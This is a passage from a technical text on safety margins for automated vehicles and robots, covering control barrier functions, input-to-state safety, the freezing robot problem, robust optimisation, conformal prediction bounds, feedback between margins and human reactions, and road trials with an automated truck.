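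vτ + ½a_F τ² + (v + a_F τ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2a_L),

or zero if this is negative. With a_F = 2 m/s², the 23.3-metre gap in the table becomes 27 metres and the lane's capacity falls to 2,250 cars an hour. Most of the addition comes from the third term, since the follower now has to brake from 21 m/s.

When the gap becomes shorter than this distance, the model allows the follower to accelerate at no more than a_F for τ seconds, then requires it to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too short. The proof goes through these episodes one at a time. Each begins with exactly the gap the response needs, so it ends without a collision, and the next begins from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying the model, has separate theorems for this situation and for two cars approaching head-on.

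For oncoming cars, the required distance is the sum of both stopping distances. At 20 m/s each, with the same reaction time and braking and no acceleration, that is 86.7 metres. The rule assumes that both drivers brake. If the other driver keeps coming, stopping in time doesn't prevent a collision, so no finite margin is enough without that assumption.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a car with others on all sides can't guarantee that none of them will hit it, and that the only way to avoid such positions is to leave the car parked. They point out that an infinite a_L means treating every car ahead as stationary, which they say rules out a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. That would settle who is responsible after a crash, but a car ahead with good tyres could still brake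 harder than the regulation assumes, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in that case.

### When no action is left

A second drawback arises when a margin requires more braking than the car can deliver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid one form of this problem by making each neighbouring car impose only an upper limit on acceleration, so the car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

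Even with a single neighbour, there may be no available action that satisfies a barrier condition. The following car from the earlier examples has h = D − 1.8v. If it is travelling at 20 m/s on the boundary of its safe set and can brake at no more than 6 m/s², full braking raises h at 10.8 m/s, while the difference between the two cars' speeds lowers it. The remainder is available to offset the disturbance.

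| Leader's speed | Largest δ under the robust condition | Smallest ε under the ISSf condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 6.0 m/s² | 0.30 |
| 15 m/s | 3.2 m/s² | 0.56 |
| 10 m/s | 0.44 m/s² | 4.05 |
| 9 m/s | no permitted action | no permitted action |

Here δ is the error in the car's own engine and brakes. If a designer sets it at 4 m/s² as a precaution, the filter has no solution when the leader is travelling at 15 m/s. The car's behaviour then depends on how the programmer handled the failure, and the theorem no longer applies.

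The last column follows from a result in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*. Write c for L_f h + α(h), the slack in the barrier condition before the control acts, and M for the most that the available controls can add to the rate of change of h. If c + M is positive, a permitted action exists exactly when

ε ≥ ‖L_g h‖²/(c + M).

If c + M is negative, as in the last row, no choice of ε helps, because the brakes cannot satisfy even the ordinary barrier condition. The designer then needs a different safe set or better brakes.

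The brakes therefore set a minimum for ε, while the disturbance sets the maximum derived earlier, 4α_c m/δ² for an allowed depth m. With the leader at 15 m/s, α_c = 0.1 and m = 2 metres, the maximum falls below the minimum once δ exceeds about 1.2 m/s². No ε then meets both limits, and the designer can accept either an excursion deeper than m or a filter that sometimes has no solution.

The paper's method chooses the function ε(h) in advance so that the condition holds at every state in the safe set. It checks a sample of states and adds an allowance for the distance between them. In a simulated cruise-control test with acceleration restricted to between −6 and 0.8 m/s², this design kept the shortest gap of the four compared and stayed within the limits, while an earlier design with hand-picked settings exceeded them. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the printed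 settings don't seem to satisfy the paper's own condition when a car is on the boundary of the safe set and travelling at the same speed as its leader, 15 m/s. The car would need to brake at over 200 m/s².

The method guarantees that a permitted action exists throughout the safe set, but not outside it, where an ISSf system may go. There, α(h) is negative and c is smaller, so the floor on ε rises. In the example with the leader at 15 m/s and δ = 1, it rises only from 0.56 to 0.57 at the edge of the enlarged set. But if the designer had set ε right at the lower floor, the car would have no permitted action at that edge.

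A robot can also always have a permitted action and still be useless, if that action is to stand still. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis (van Dolderen, 2025), simulated a robot that had to pass between fixed obstacles with only an uncertain estimate of its position. With one worst-case margin everywhere, the robot needed 0.97 metres of clearance beyond its own width and never reached its goal, although a collision-free path existed. Using a smaller error bound where the sensors were good reduced the required clearance to 0.45 metres, which was still too much.

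Only a third version got through. It also made local estimates of how sensitive the barrier condition was to position errors. When progress stalled, it ignored the most extreme estimates and slowed down. It needed 0.34 metres of extra clearance. Ignoring the extremes gives up the strict worst-case guarantee, although the robot had no collisions in these runs. When van Dolderen raised the maximum sensor noise from 0.10 to 0.15 metres, this version got stuck too.

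### The freezing robot

People make the problem worse because they move. Suppose a robot knows where everyone in a room is and how fast they are walking, and allows for each of them to accelerate by up to 1 m/s² in any direction. After one second, a person could be anywhere in a circle of radius half a metre around the predicted position, and after two seconds the radius is two metres. If there is one person for every ten square metres, the circles have the same total area as the floor after 1.9 seconds. A robot that has to stay out of every circle soon has no free floor to move into.

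Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. The robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Growing uncertainty seemed to be the cause, so many researchers tried to reduce it. Some built better models of how individuals walk. Others held the predicted uncertainty constant, reasoning that the robot would soon detect everyone again and could replan.

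Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that neither approach can work in general. Suppose the robot knows every person's future path exactly, and scores its possible paths by their length plus a penalty for collisions. Because the other paths are fixed, each extra person takes away free space and the best remaining score can only get worse. In a dense enough crowd, no acceptable path is left and the robot freezes, even with no uncertainty about where people will go. Adding uncertainty makes the score worse still, because it enlarges the area each person might occupy.

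A robot can freeze even when the crowd isn't dense. Three people walking abreast can block a corridor for a robot that expects them to keep walking straight, though they would move apart for anyone coming the other way. Freezing also isn't always safe. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot swerved so far to avoid people that it ran into a wall.

The weak point is the word "exactly". The planner predicts the paths people would take if the robot had no effect on them, and people in crowds constantly adjust to each other. Trautman therefore predicts everyone's path jointly, with the robot as one more member of the crowd. The model starts with a separate prediction for each individual. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair and each moment,

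1 − q·e^(−d²/(2s²)),

where d is the distance between the two, q is just below 1 and s sets how much room they like to keep. The factor is close to zero when two people would collide and close to one when they are far apart. Combinations in which everyone gives way a little become the most probable, and the robot follows its own part of the best one.

Trautman rejected a simpler model in which people always make way for the robot. A robot that relied on it would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint model still assumes that people notice the robot and will help avoid a collision. If someone doesn't, the robot's observations eventually outweigh the assumption and it goes around them, but by then it is closer to that person than a cautious planner would have allowed.

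Trautman tested the cooperation model at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. He followed the robot and stopped it whenever it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision, and he counted those runs as unsafe. Without the model, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with it.

The comparison somewhat favours the cooperative planner, because more of the other planner's runs were in dense crowds. Trautman gives the results by density. If both planners had faced the other planner's mix of crowds, the cooperative planner's failure rate would have been about 32%, so the improvement is closer to twofold than threefold. Trautman also judged the runs of a planner he had designed. In crowds above 0.8 people per square metre, where patrons stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, both planners failed consistently.

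The conditions suited the assumption that people would step aside. The robot wore a sun hat and played a film on its tablet face to catch people's attention. Its top speed was 0.3 m/s and it could stop in about half a second, so it needed at most 15 centimetres to stop if someone didn't move. A car travelling at 20 m/s with the brakes in the earlier example needs 43 metres.

### The price of robustness

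Another way to reduce a margin is to assume that not everything goes wrong at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim developed this idea for optimisation problems in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Suppose a planner chooses amounts x_1 to x_n, none of them negative, and their total cost must stay below a limit C. Each unit of x_j normally costs a_j but may cost up to r_j more or less. Full protection reserves enough for every cost to be at its highest together. Bertsimas and Sim instead choose a number Γ between 0 and n, and for whole numbers their condition is

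Σ a_j x_j + (the Γ largest of the amounts r_j x_j) ≤ C.

Γ ranges from 0, which gives no margin, to n, which gives full protection. For values in between, the limit is certain to hold if at most Γ costs differ from their normal values. If more differ, and the deviations are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

For example, suppose 100 programs share a computer, and each normally uses one unit of capacity but may use anywhere from zero to two. Full protection takes 200 units, a reserve of 100 above normal use. With Γ = 31, the owner provides 131 units, which cuts the reserve by more than two thirds. The probability of an overload is then at most 0.8%. If each program independently uses either zero or two units, with equal chances, the actual probability is about 0.1%.

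The saving depends on having many programs. With ten programs, keeping the formula's limit below 1% requires Γ = 10, which is full protection. A car following one leader has nothing to average over, so this method can't shorten its gap.

The saving also requires the programs to be independent, and even a small correlation can eliminate it. In the example where each program uses zero or two units, the standard deviation of total demand is 10 units if the programs are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 33. The reserve of 31 units then covers less than one standard deviation, and if total demand roughly follows a bell curve, an overload occurs about one time in six.

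Programs stop being independent when they run the same code on the same input or all retry a failed request at the same moment, and people do when they react to the same news or to each other. Drivers in a queue, for example, brake because the car ahead has braked, so one hard stop makes the next more likely. A shared trigger also sets a minimum risk that the formula leaves out. If some event pushes all 100 programs to two units on one day in fifty, the computer is overloaded on at least 2% of days unless the owner pays for a Γ that gives nearly full protection.

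## Bounds estimated from data and people who react

A bound that no disturbance can exceed is often impractical, so a designer may settle for one that disturbances rarely exceed. The designer can estimate such a bound from records of past behaviour and prove how often it will hold. The proof assumes that future disturbances follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, which may not be true if people change their behaviour in response to the controller.

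### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose a car predicts how far its leader will travel in the next two seconds. Engineers build the predictor from one set of drives and keep a second set apart, which is the "split" in the name. They run the predictor once on each drive in the second set and score it by its error in metres. Then they sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take as δ the score with rank

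⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here α is the share of exceedances that the designer accepts, and it has nothing to do with the function α(h) in the barrier condition. With 19 drives and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors were 1.6, 2.0 and 3.4 metres, δ is 2.0 metres.

If the next drive comes from the same process as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the 18th smallest recorded score, so the coverage is at least 90%. A poor predictor makes δ large but doesn't invalidate the result. The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the N + 1 errors is equally likely.

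When the formula gives a rank higher than the number of records, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set the bound to infinity, because the records can't support any finite value. With 98 records and α = 0.01, the formula gives rank 99, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound with 99% coverage therefore needs at least 99 records, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest error on record. For a miss rate of one in a million, it needs at least 999,999.

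These percentages are averages over all the sets of records the engineers might have collected, and a particular set can give lower coverage. When δ is the largest of 99 errors, its true coverage is below 99% about 37% of the time and below 97% about 5% of the time. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, choose a higher rank so that the coverage reaches its target with a stated confidence. With 300 records, a target of 90% and a confidence of 90%, they take the 278th score, where the basic rule would take the 271st. Requiring this confidence roughly triples the smallest usable number of records.

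| Target coverage | Fewest records, on average over sets | Fewest records, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| All but one in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

Engineers can collect 300 drives in a few days, but collecting three million is much harder, particularly since every change to the predictor or the car may require new drives.

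Even a correct bound gives no information about the size of the rare exceedances. A designer who estimates δ from records therefore has a reason to prefer an ISSf filter, which degrades gradually, to a robust filter, which can fail abruptly when a disturbance slightly exceeds δ.

### Using the same bound many times

Coverage of 99% means that the disturbance has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound in a single use. Over 100 independent uses, the chance of at least one exceedance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A lender who sets a daily margin at 99% coverage should expect two or three exceedances in a year of trading.

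The 63% figure applies to a bound whose true coverage is exactly 99%. If engineers instead set δ once, at the largest of 99 recorded errors, and then use it 100 times, the chance that at least one new error exceeds it is about 50%. This is because the largest of all 199 errors is about as likely to be a new one as an old one. Either way, 99% coverage isn't a strong guarantee for a controller that runs all day.

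Mestres and colleagues prove the corresponding result for barrier functions. If the filter satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − p at each step, the system stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least (1 − p)^H. To keep the total risk to 1% over 100 steps, p can be at most about 0.01%, which requires nearly 10,000 records under the conformal rule. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so keeping the risk to 1% per hour would require about 3.6 million records.

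Engineers can avoid much of this multiplication by giving each drive a single score, its largest error at any moment. With 99 recorded drives, the resulting bound holds throughout 99% of future drives. This also handles the strong dependence between errors a tenth of a second apart. δ is larger, though, because each score is now the worst of thousands of errors. The multiplication also returns across a fleet. If 100 cars each make one drive a day, an error will probably exceed the bound in one of them every day or two.

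### Disturbances without an upper limit

If random disturbances have no maximum size, one will eventually exceed any fixed margin, because the chance of this at each step doesn't shrink over time. For example, if each disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, and the controller restores a five-metre margin before every step, a disturbance will exceed the margin in the dangerous direction about once in 3.5 million steps. At ten steps a second, that is about once every four days. A six-metre margin lasts about three years on average. These waiting times depend on the bell curve being accurate five or six standard deviations from the centre, where there are hardly any data to check it.

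To limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, consider a controller that acts at separate steps, with noise at each step that is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The function h can't exceed some maximum M. At every state, the filter has to choose an action for which the next value of h is on average at least ρh, where the designer picks ρ between 0 and 1. The probability that h falls below zero within K steps is then at most

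1 − (h₀/M)ρ^K,

where h₀ is the value of h at the start.

The proof uses the shortfall M − h, which is never negative. Cosner and colleagues rescale and shift it so that it doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever exceeds a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. The system can leave the safe set only if the rescaled shortfall passes a particular level, so applying the inequality at that level gives the formula.

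Suppose the following car's controller counts at most 18 metres of surplus headway, so that M = 18, and the designer chooses ρ = 0.999. Starting from h = 18, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most 9.5% over 100 steps and at most 63% over 1,000. The theorem also bounds the probability of going a given distance outside the safe set, which makes it similar to a probabilistic version of ISSf. For example, the probability that h falls more than 18 metres below zero within 100 steps is at most 4.9%.

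From h = 9, however, the limit is already 50% after one step, because the condition restricts only the average of h. A gamble that takes h to 18 half the time and just below zero otherwise has an average of about 9 and satisfies the condition, and the limit is accurate for it. For a car that wobbles by a few centimetres, the limit is far too high.

Knowing more about the noise allows a smaller safety margin. Mestres and colleagues give a condition that uses the variance as well as the average. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the average has to clear the threshold by 9.95 standard deviations to keep the chance of a violation at one step to 1%. A margin of 2.33 is enough if the noise is known to follow a bell curve. For a one-in-a-million chance, the figures are 1,000 and 4.75.

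### Records that go out of date

All these results assume that the disturbances keep coming from the same distribution. Drivers behave differently in rain or heavy traffic, so bounds from dry, empty roads may fail there. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle such changes by letting the car observe a quantity such as traffic density. A model trained on past data generates artificial records for the current density, and the planner calculates its bound from them. Because these records are imperfect, the planner adds an allowance based on an assumed limit on how far the model differs from reality.

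Changing one car's margin changes how other people respond to it, though it doesn't usually change traffic density. If the car starts to leave longer gaps, more drivers may cut in. If it passes pedestrians more closely, they may jump aside. This policy-induced shift makes the problem circular, because the margin depends on records of how people behave, and their behavior depends on the margin. Collecting more records under the old margin doesn't help, because they describe people's responses to a controller that will no longer be on the road.

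### An allowance for people's reactions

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) breaks the circular dependence between margin and behaviour by limiting how much each change of margin can change behaviour. In its example, a car meets a pedestrian. A fixed model predicts the pedestrian's path, and the score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted path and the real one. The car's planner surrounds the predicted path with a tube of radius r and keeps a minimum distance from everything inside it. In each episode, the car drives the same plan many times, and the conformal method gives a radius q that would have covered the required share of those runs. The planner then has to choose the radius for the next episode, in which the car will drive differently.

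The first ingredient is a sensitivity bound. If no command in the new plan differs from the old one by more than some amount, the pedestrian's path moves by at most β times that amount. The number β builds up step by step. A changed command moves the car, the car's new position alters the pedestrian's next step, and that difference carries over into every later step. For a plan with T steps,

β = (L_yx A + L_yu)(1 + L_yy + L_yy² + … + L_yy^(T−1)).

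A is the most the car's position can change when every command changes by one unit. L_yx and L_yu limit how strongly the car's position and command, respectively, can affect the pedestrian's position one step later, and L_yy limits the effect of the pedestrian's own current position.

The planner has a sensitivity too. When the radius changes by one unit, the plan changes by at most L_U. Multiplying the two gives the loop gain κ = βL_U, which is the most that a unit change in the radius can change the radius that people's behaviour then requires. The new radius is therefore large enough if

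r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

The smallest solution is (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ) when q is at most r_old, and (q − κr_old)/(1 − κ) when q is larger. The second formula requires κ < 1. If κ is 1 or more, each extra metre of radius could change behaviour enough to require at least another metre, so no radius would be guaranteed to be large enough.

A small example shows what the allowance does. Suppose pedestrians stray further from their predicted paths when the car passes closer, so that a car using a radius of r metres needs one of 3 − r/2 metres. Changing r by one metre then changes the required radius by half a metre, so κ is 0.5. The car starts with a cautious radius of four metres. One planner then adopts the radius that the latest records support, and the other adds the allowance to that radius.

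| Episode | Radius from latest records | Radius really needed | Radius with allowance | Radius really needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m | 1 m | 4 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 2.5 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 1.75 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 1.75 m | 2.13 m | 2 m | 2 m |

The first planner's radius is too small in episodes 1 and 3, even though its records are accurate every time. The second planner's radius is never too small, but this depends on the designer's estimate of κ. If the designer believed that κ was 0.25, the second planner would choose 1.6 metres in episode 1, when the car needs 2.2. Overestimating κ as 0.8 would be safe but slower, with a radius of 2.33 metres in episode 1 and 2.06 in episode 2.

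Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius approaches a stable value if κ is below one third. Random errors in the estimates of q then leave the radius within 1/(1 − 3κ) times the largest error from that value. This factor is 2.5 at κ = 0.2 and 10 at κ = 0.3. The limit of one third comes from the case where the radius has to grow. If the radius only shrinks, the same argument works for any κ below 1.

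### The simulated pedestrian and the quadcopters

In the car-and-pedestrian simulation, the target was 90% coverage and the car drove each plan 1,000 times. The pedestrian walked at a constant velocity, with a little random movement, and moved away from the car faster as it came closer. By design, the predictor did not include this reaction. With the allowance, the radius shrank from its conservative starting value to about 0.78, in the simulation's units of distance, and coverage stayed at or above the target. Two methods that never updated their estimate used radii of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. Coverage also fell to nearly zero in the early episodes for a method that recalibrated after each episode but added no allowance, then recovered once the radius had settled.

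Coverage collapsed partly because the pedestrian's reaction was so regular. Random movement typically adds up to only about 0.11 in each direction over a whole run. Most of the prediction error comes from the pedestrian stepping away from the car, which happens in every run, so a radius that is somewhat too small fails in nearly all of them. A pedestrian who leaves the tube does not necessarily collide with the car, though. This pedestrian always moves away from it, so many of the prediction errors may have been in the safe direction.

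In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others, and coming within 11.5 centimetres of another counted as a collision. The radius began at 8 metres. Records from the first episode supported a radius of 1.31 metres, but with κ set at 0.6 the rule allowed a reduction only to 3.82. By the fifth update the radius was about 1.02 metres, below the initial estimate of 1.31, which suggests that the other quadcopters flew more predictably once the first one stopped making wide detours. A reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

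The value of 0.6 exceeds the limit of one third that the convergence proof requires, although the radius mostly shrank. The quadcopter test is also weak evidence that the allowance prevents accidents, because all four methods compared avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so changes in one aircraft's margin had little effect on them. The practical gain in this test was a smaller margin.

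No person took part in either simulation. The pedestrian was a formula, so it is possible to calculate how strongly it reacts. Even then, the sensitivity bound β can be extremely loose. When the pedestrian is at least 0.8 from the car, the formula for β gives about 190, which would allow a 0.1 change in the car's speed to move the pedestrian by up to 19 units. But the pedestrian reacts too slowly for any two runs to differ by more than about 10. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that β grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and they suggest estimating it from trial runs at several radii. Estimating β adds another chance of error to the guarantee, and the trial runs have to include the strongest reactions.

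Nobody knows β in advance for real pedestrians. A small change in a car's speed can make someone cross instead of wait, and there may be no modest limit on the reaction near such a decision. The method also assumes that people respond to the current plan in the same way in every episode. If pedestrians learn over several months that automated cars always stop, they will respond differently to the same plan, and an allowance for the car's own changes does not cover that. The guarantee also assumes that the starting radius is safe.

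### Guarantees after convergence and guarantees for teams

Binny and Dixit use a simpler iteration. The car first drives without any margin for prediction errors and collects records. It then calculates a margin from them, drives with that margin and collects new records, repeating this until the margin stops changing. They prove that the margin settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the calculated margin changes when behaviour changes, which they argue is at most 1 under mild assumptions. The second is how much behaviour changes when the margin changes. Under those assumptions, then, the margin settles if people don't react too strongly to it.

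Their guarantee applies to the stable point at the end of the process. Until then the margin may be too small, as it was for the first planner in the table. This hardly matters in a simulator, where Binny and Dixit improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in encounters between two or three agents. On a road, the episodes before convergence would involve real pedestrians. The method's advantage is that the car never needs a value for people's sensitivity. But the engineers can't know beforehand whether the process will converge, and if it doesn't, they have no guarantee at any stage.

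Cherenson and Panagou, like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, promise coverage after every update, and they extend the idea to teams of robots with no central computer. Robots on the same mission affect each other's errors, so counting each robot as a separate record would exaggerate the evidence. Each mission therefore supplies one score for each type of robot. The designer can let a few robots exceed their bounds. If four out of five have to stay within them, for example, the score is the fourth-smallest error. The robots find the required ranks by passing messages to their neighbours. If no new set of margins satisfies the condition, the robots return to their cautious starting values.

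In a simulation of six drones carrying a load together, Cherenson and Panagou used the drones' equations of motion to derive sensitivities of 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones. Both types started with a margin of 1.5 newtons, which fell to 0.16 for the light drones but only to 1.48 for the heavy ones. Coverage was 99.9% and 96.1% respectively, against a target of 90%. In a second simulation, teams of ground and aerial robots moved in formation around obstacles. A version of the method that ignored the effect of changing the margins fell below its target coverage and had more collisions after the first update.

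The formation study used sensitivities of 9.4 and 10.3, so each update, which took 300 missions, could move a margin at most about a tenth of the way to the value that the records support. A margin that is too small can't grow gradually, so the team has to return to its starting values. A designer who is unsure how strongly others react can choose a high sensitivity to be safe, but will then wait a long time for a useful margin. Cherenson and Panagou could also work from the control programs of every robot in the team, which a car's designer can't do for the drivers around it.

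### When two systems disturb each other

A margin that changes people's behaviour, which then changes the margin, is a feedback loop. Control theory has a standard test for such loops, the small-gain theorem, and Lyu, Xu and Hong, in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints*, adapt it to safety. Take two systems with barrier functions h₁ and h₂. In the simplest case they satisfy

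h₁' ≥ −a₁h₁ + b₁h₂ − d₁,
h₂' ≥ −a₂h₂ + b₂h₁ − d₂.

The constants a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each system returns to its safe set. The constants b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly each is pushed out when the other has left its own safe set, and d₁ and d₂ are outside disturbances. If the second system stays one metre outside its safe set, it can hold the first b₁/a₁ metres outside, and this ratio is called the first system's gain. The first system then pushes on the second in turn. If the product of the two gains is below 1, each round of this feedback adds less than the one before, and the total stays finite.

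Suppose two automated cars drive side by side, each in its own permitted strip of road, and h₁ and h₂ are their distances in metres from the outer edges. When one car drifts out of its strip, the other steers away and may cross its own edge. Let a₁ = a₂ = 1 per second, so that the gains are b₁ and b₂, and let gusts push each car outwards at up to 0.1 m/s. The second car's gain is 0.8. The table shows the furthest each car can go over its edge if both start inside their strips.

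| First car's gain | Product of gains | First car's excursion | Second car's excursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 m | 0.18 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 m | 0.30 m |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 m | 0.9 m |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 5.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | no limit | no limit |

In the first four rows, both cars stay in their strips if there is no wind. In the last row, once both cars are slightly outside their strips, their excursions double about every seven seconds even without wind. The fourth row passes the small-gain test but is still useless on a real road, so a designer needs a product well below 1.

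For the second row, the theorem's own limits on the excursions are 0.27 and 0.34 metres at best, close to the true values and much tighter than the ISSf limit in the earlier example with x ≤ 2. The theorem also covers gains that vary with the size of the excursion, and safety conditions that must be differentiated several times before the control appears, such as a minimum distance between cars.

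Checking that each system is safe by itself does not show that they are safe when connected. Lyu and colleagues give an example of two systems that each return to their safe sets when left alone. When the two are connected and start one unit outside those sets, at least one goes to minus infinity within half a second. Their main simulation has two inverted pendulums on carts, joined by a spring. Each pendulum has its own controller and must stay above a minimum angle. Without outside disturbances, both did. Under constant disturbances of 10 and 20 units, the pendulum whose results are shown fell below its minimum, but by less than the theorem's bounds of 0.169 and 0.337 radians, respectively.

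The loop gain κ in the pedestrian example is also a product of gains, the planner's response to the margin multiplied by the pedestrian's response to the plan. Programs that resend failed requests to an overloaded server can form such a loop too. In all these cases, engineers need a number for each side to apply the test. Two companies that build automated cars could publish their gains and check the product before the cars meet. If a person drives the second car, engineers have to estimate a₂ and b₂ from recorded behaviour, and a startled driver may swerve much harder than the recorded drivers did.

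## Road trials with an automated truck

Engineers can measure how far a vehicle's braking departs from what was commanded, whereas they can only estimate how hard a startled driver will swerve. Alan and colleagues made this measurement on a class 8 truck, the heaviest class of American road truck, and used the result to set δ for an input-to-state-safe controller. The truck had no trailer, and a person steered it while the controller set its acceleration. It followed a car at 16 m/s (58 km/h) until the car braked hard. Radio units in both vehicles gave the truck the car's position, speed and acceleration.

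### The required gap

The design assumes that the leader accelerates at no more than 5 m/s², brakes at no more than 10 m/s² and never exceeds 20 m/s. The safe set requires a gap, in metres, of at least

2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_L + 0.03v² − 0.03v·v_L − 0.03v_L²,

where v is the truck's speed and v_L the leader's. The barrier function h is the actual gap minus this requirement. The required gap is 2 metres when both vehicles stand still and 21.5 metres when both travel at 16 m/s. If the leader has stopped and the truck is still moving at 16 m/s, it is 27.3 metres. The truck's cruise controller aims for 25 metres at 16 m/s, so h is normally about 3.5 metres.

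### Why the ordinary barrier controller failed

In a simulation without disturbances, the cruise controller alone stopped the truck without a crash but broke the gap requirement. Adding an ordinary barrier filter fixed this. On the real truck, both versions consistently broke the requirement, and one run with the cruise controller alone ended in a collision.

The filter's model assumes that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded, but the brakes responded late. Alan and colleagues treated this mismatch as the matched disturbance described earlier, rather than modeling the engine and brakes in more detail. The measured disturbance peaked at about 4 m/s², and they set δ at 4.5. When they added the recorded disturbance to the simulation, the ordinary filter failed there too, while a filter with the ISSf correction kept the required gap.

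The 4 m/s² measurement comes from runs with the ordinary filter. When brakes respond late, the size of the error depends on how abruptly the command changes. A filter that brakes more sharply could therefore cause a larger error than its designers measured, and the allowance for this was only 0.5 m/s².

A later theoretical paper, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), models the delay directly. Its controller predicts the state the vehicle will be in when the command takes effect, and chooses the command for that state. In a car-following simulation, this made the car behave as it would without the delay. A robust version kept the car within its limits even when the assumed delay was half the true one.

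### Results with the ISSf correction

For the next trials, Alan and colleagues used tunable ISSf with ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh), so ε is constant when λ = 0. They tested nine settings three times each, and the table gives six of those settings. A positive value in the third column means the truck always kept the required gap.

| ε₀ | λ | Lowest h in the trials | Increase in following distance | Guaranteed floor on h |
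|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 22.09 m | 25.43 m | −40.5 m |
| 4 | 0 | 1.02 m | 4.69 m | −202.5 m |
| 5 | 0 | −0.45 m | 3.54 m | −253.1 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 m | 4.70 m | −4.38 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.78 m | 4.34 m | −7.01 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.27 m | 2.22 m | −3.80 m |

Five of the nine settings met the requirement. With ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0, the truck had 22 metres to spare, but it followed at about 50 metres instead of the intended 25. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, it had only 35 centimetres to spare and followed at just under 30 metres.

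A lane of five-metre vehicles travelling at 16 m/s with 25-metre gaps would carry about 1,920 vehicles an hour. It would carry 1,660 at the following distance for ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, and 1,040 at the distance for ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.

The longer distance follows from the ISSf condition. When both vehicles travel steadily at the same speed, h doesn't change, so the condition becomes α_c h ≥ ‖L_g h‖²/ε(h). At 16 m/s, L_g h is −1.58, and α_c is 0.1. With ε fixed at 0.8, h must be at least 31 metres, which means a gap of 53 metres, close to the 50 that Alan and colleagues measured. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, ε grows with h, so the correction weakens as the truck drops back. The same calculation gives a gap of 27 metres, compared with a measured 30.

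*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a mobile robot with errors in its measured position. The robot slowed earlier and strayed further from its intended path with a fixed correction than with a correction that varied with h.

With the four failed settings, the gap fell short of the requirement by 0.45 to 1.27 metres, but the truck never reached the car's recorded position. The required gap is at least 2 metres at the speeds in the design, so contact would require h to be −2 or lower.

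### Comparing the trials with the theorem

The last column of the table shows how far h could fall, according to the theorem, if the disturbance reached 4.5 m/s². The floor is the solution of

h = −ε₀e^(λh) × 4.5²/(4 × 0.1) = −50.6 ε₀e^(λh).

For ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0, this gives −40.5 metres. For ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, h appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives −4.38 metres. The floor is much higher in the second case because the correction strengthens as h falls.

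Even so, none of the nine floors rules out a collision. Alan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the paper's figures. At standstill the required gap is 2 metres, so the bumpers touch when h reaches −2, and the highest floor in the table is −3.80. A floor of −4.38 allows the truck to hit a stationary car at up to 7 km/h, and a floor of −40.5 allows a collision at up to 79 km/h, which is above the cruise controller's highest target speed. For ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the theorem rules out contact only if the disturbance stays below about 1.9 m/s², less than half of what Alan and colleagues measured.

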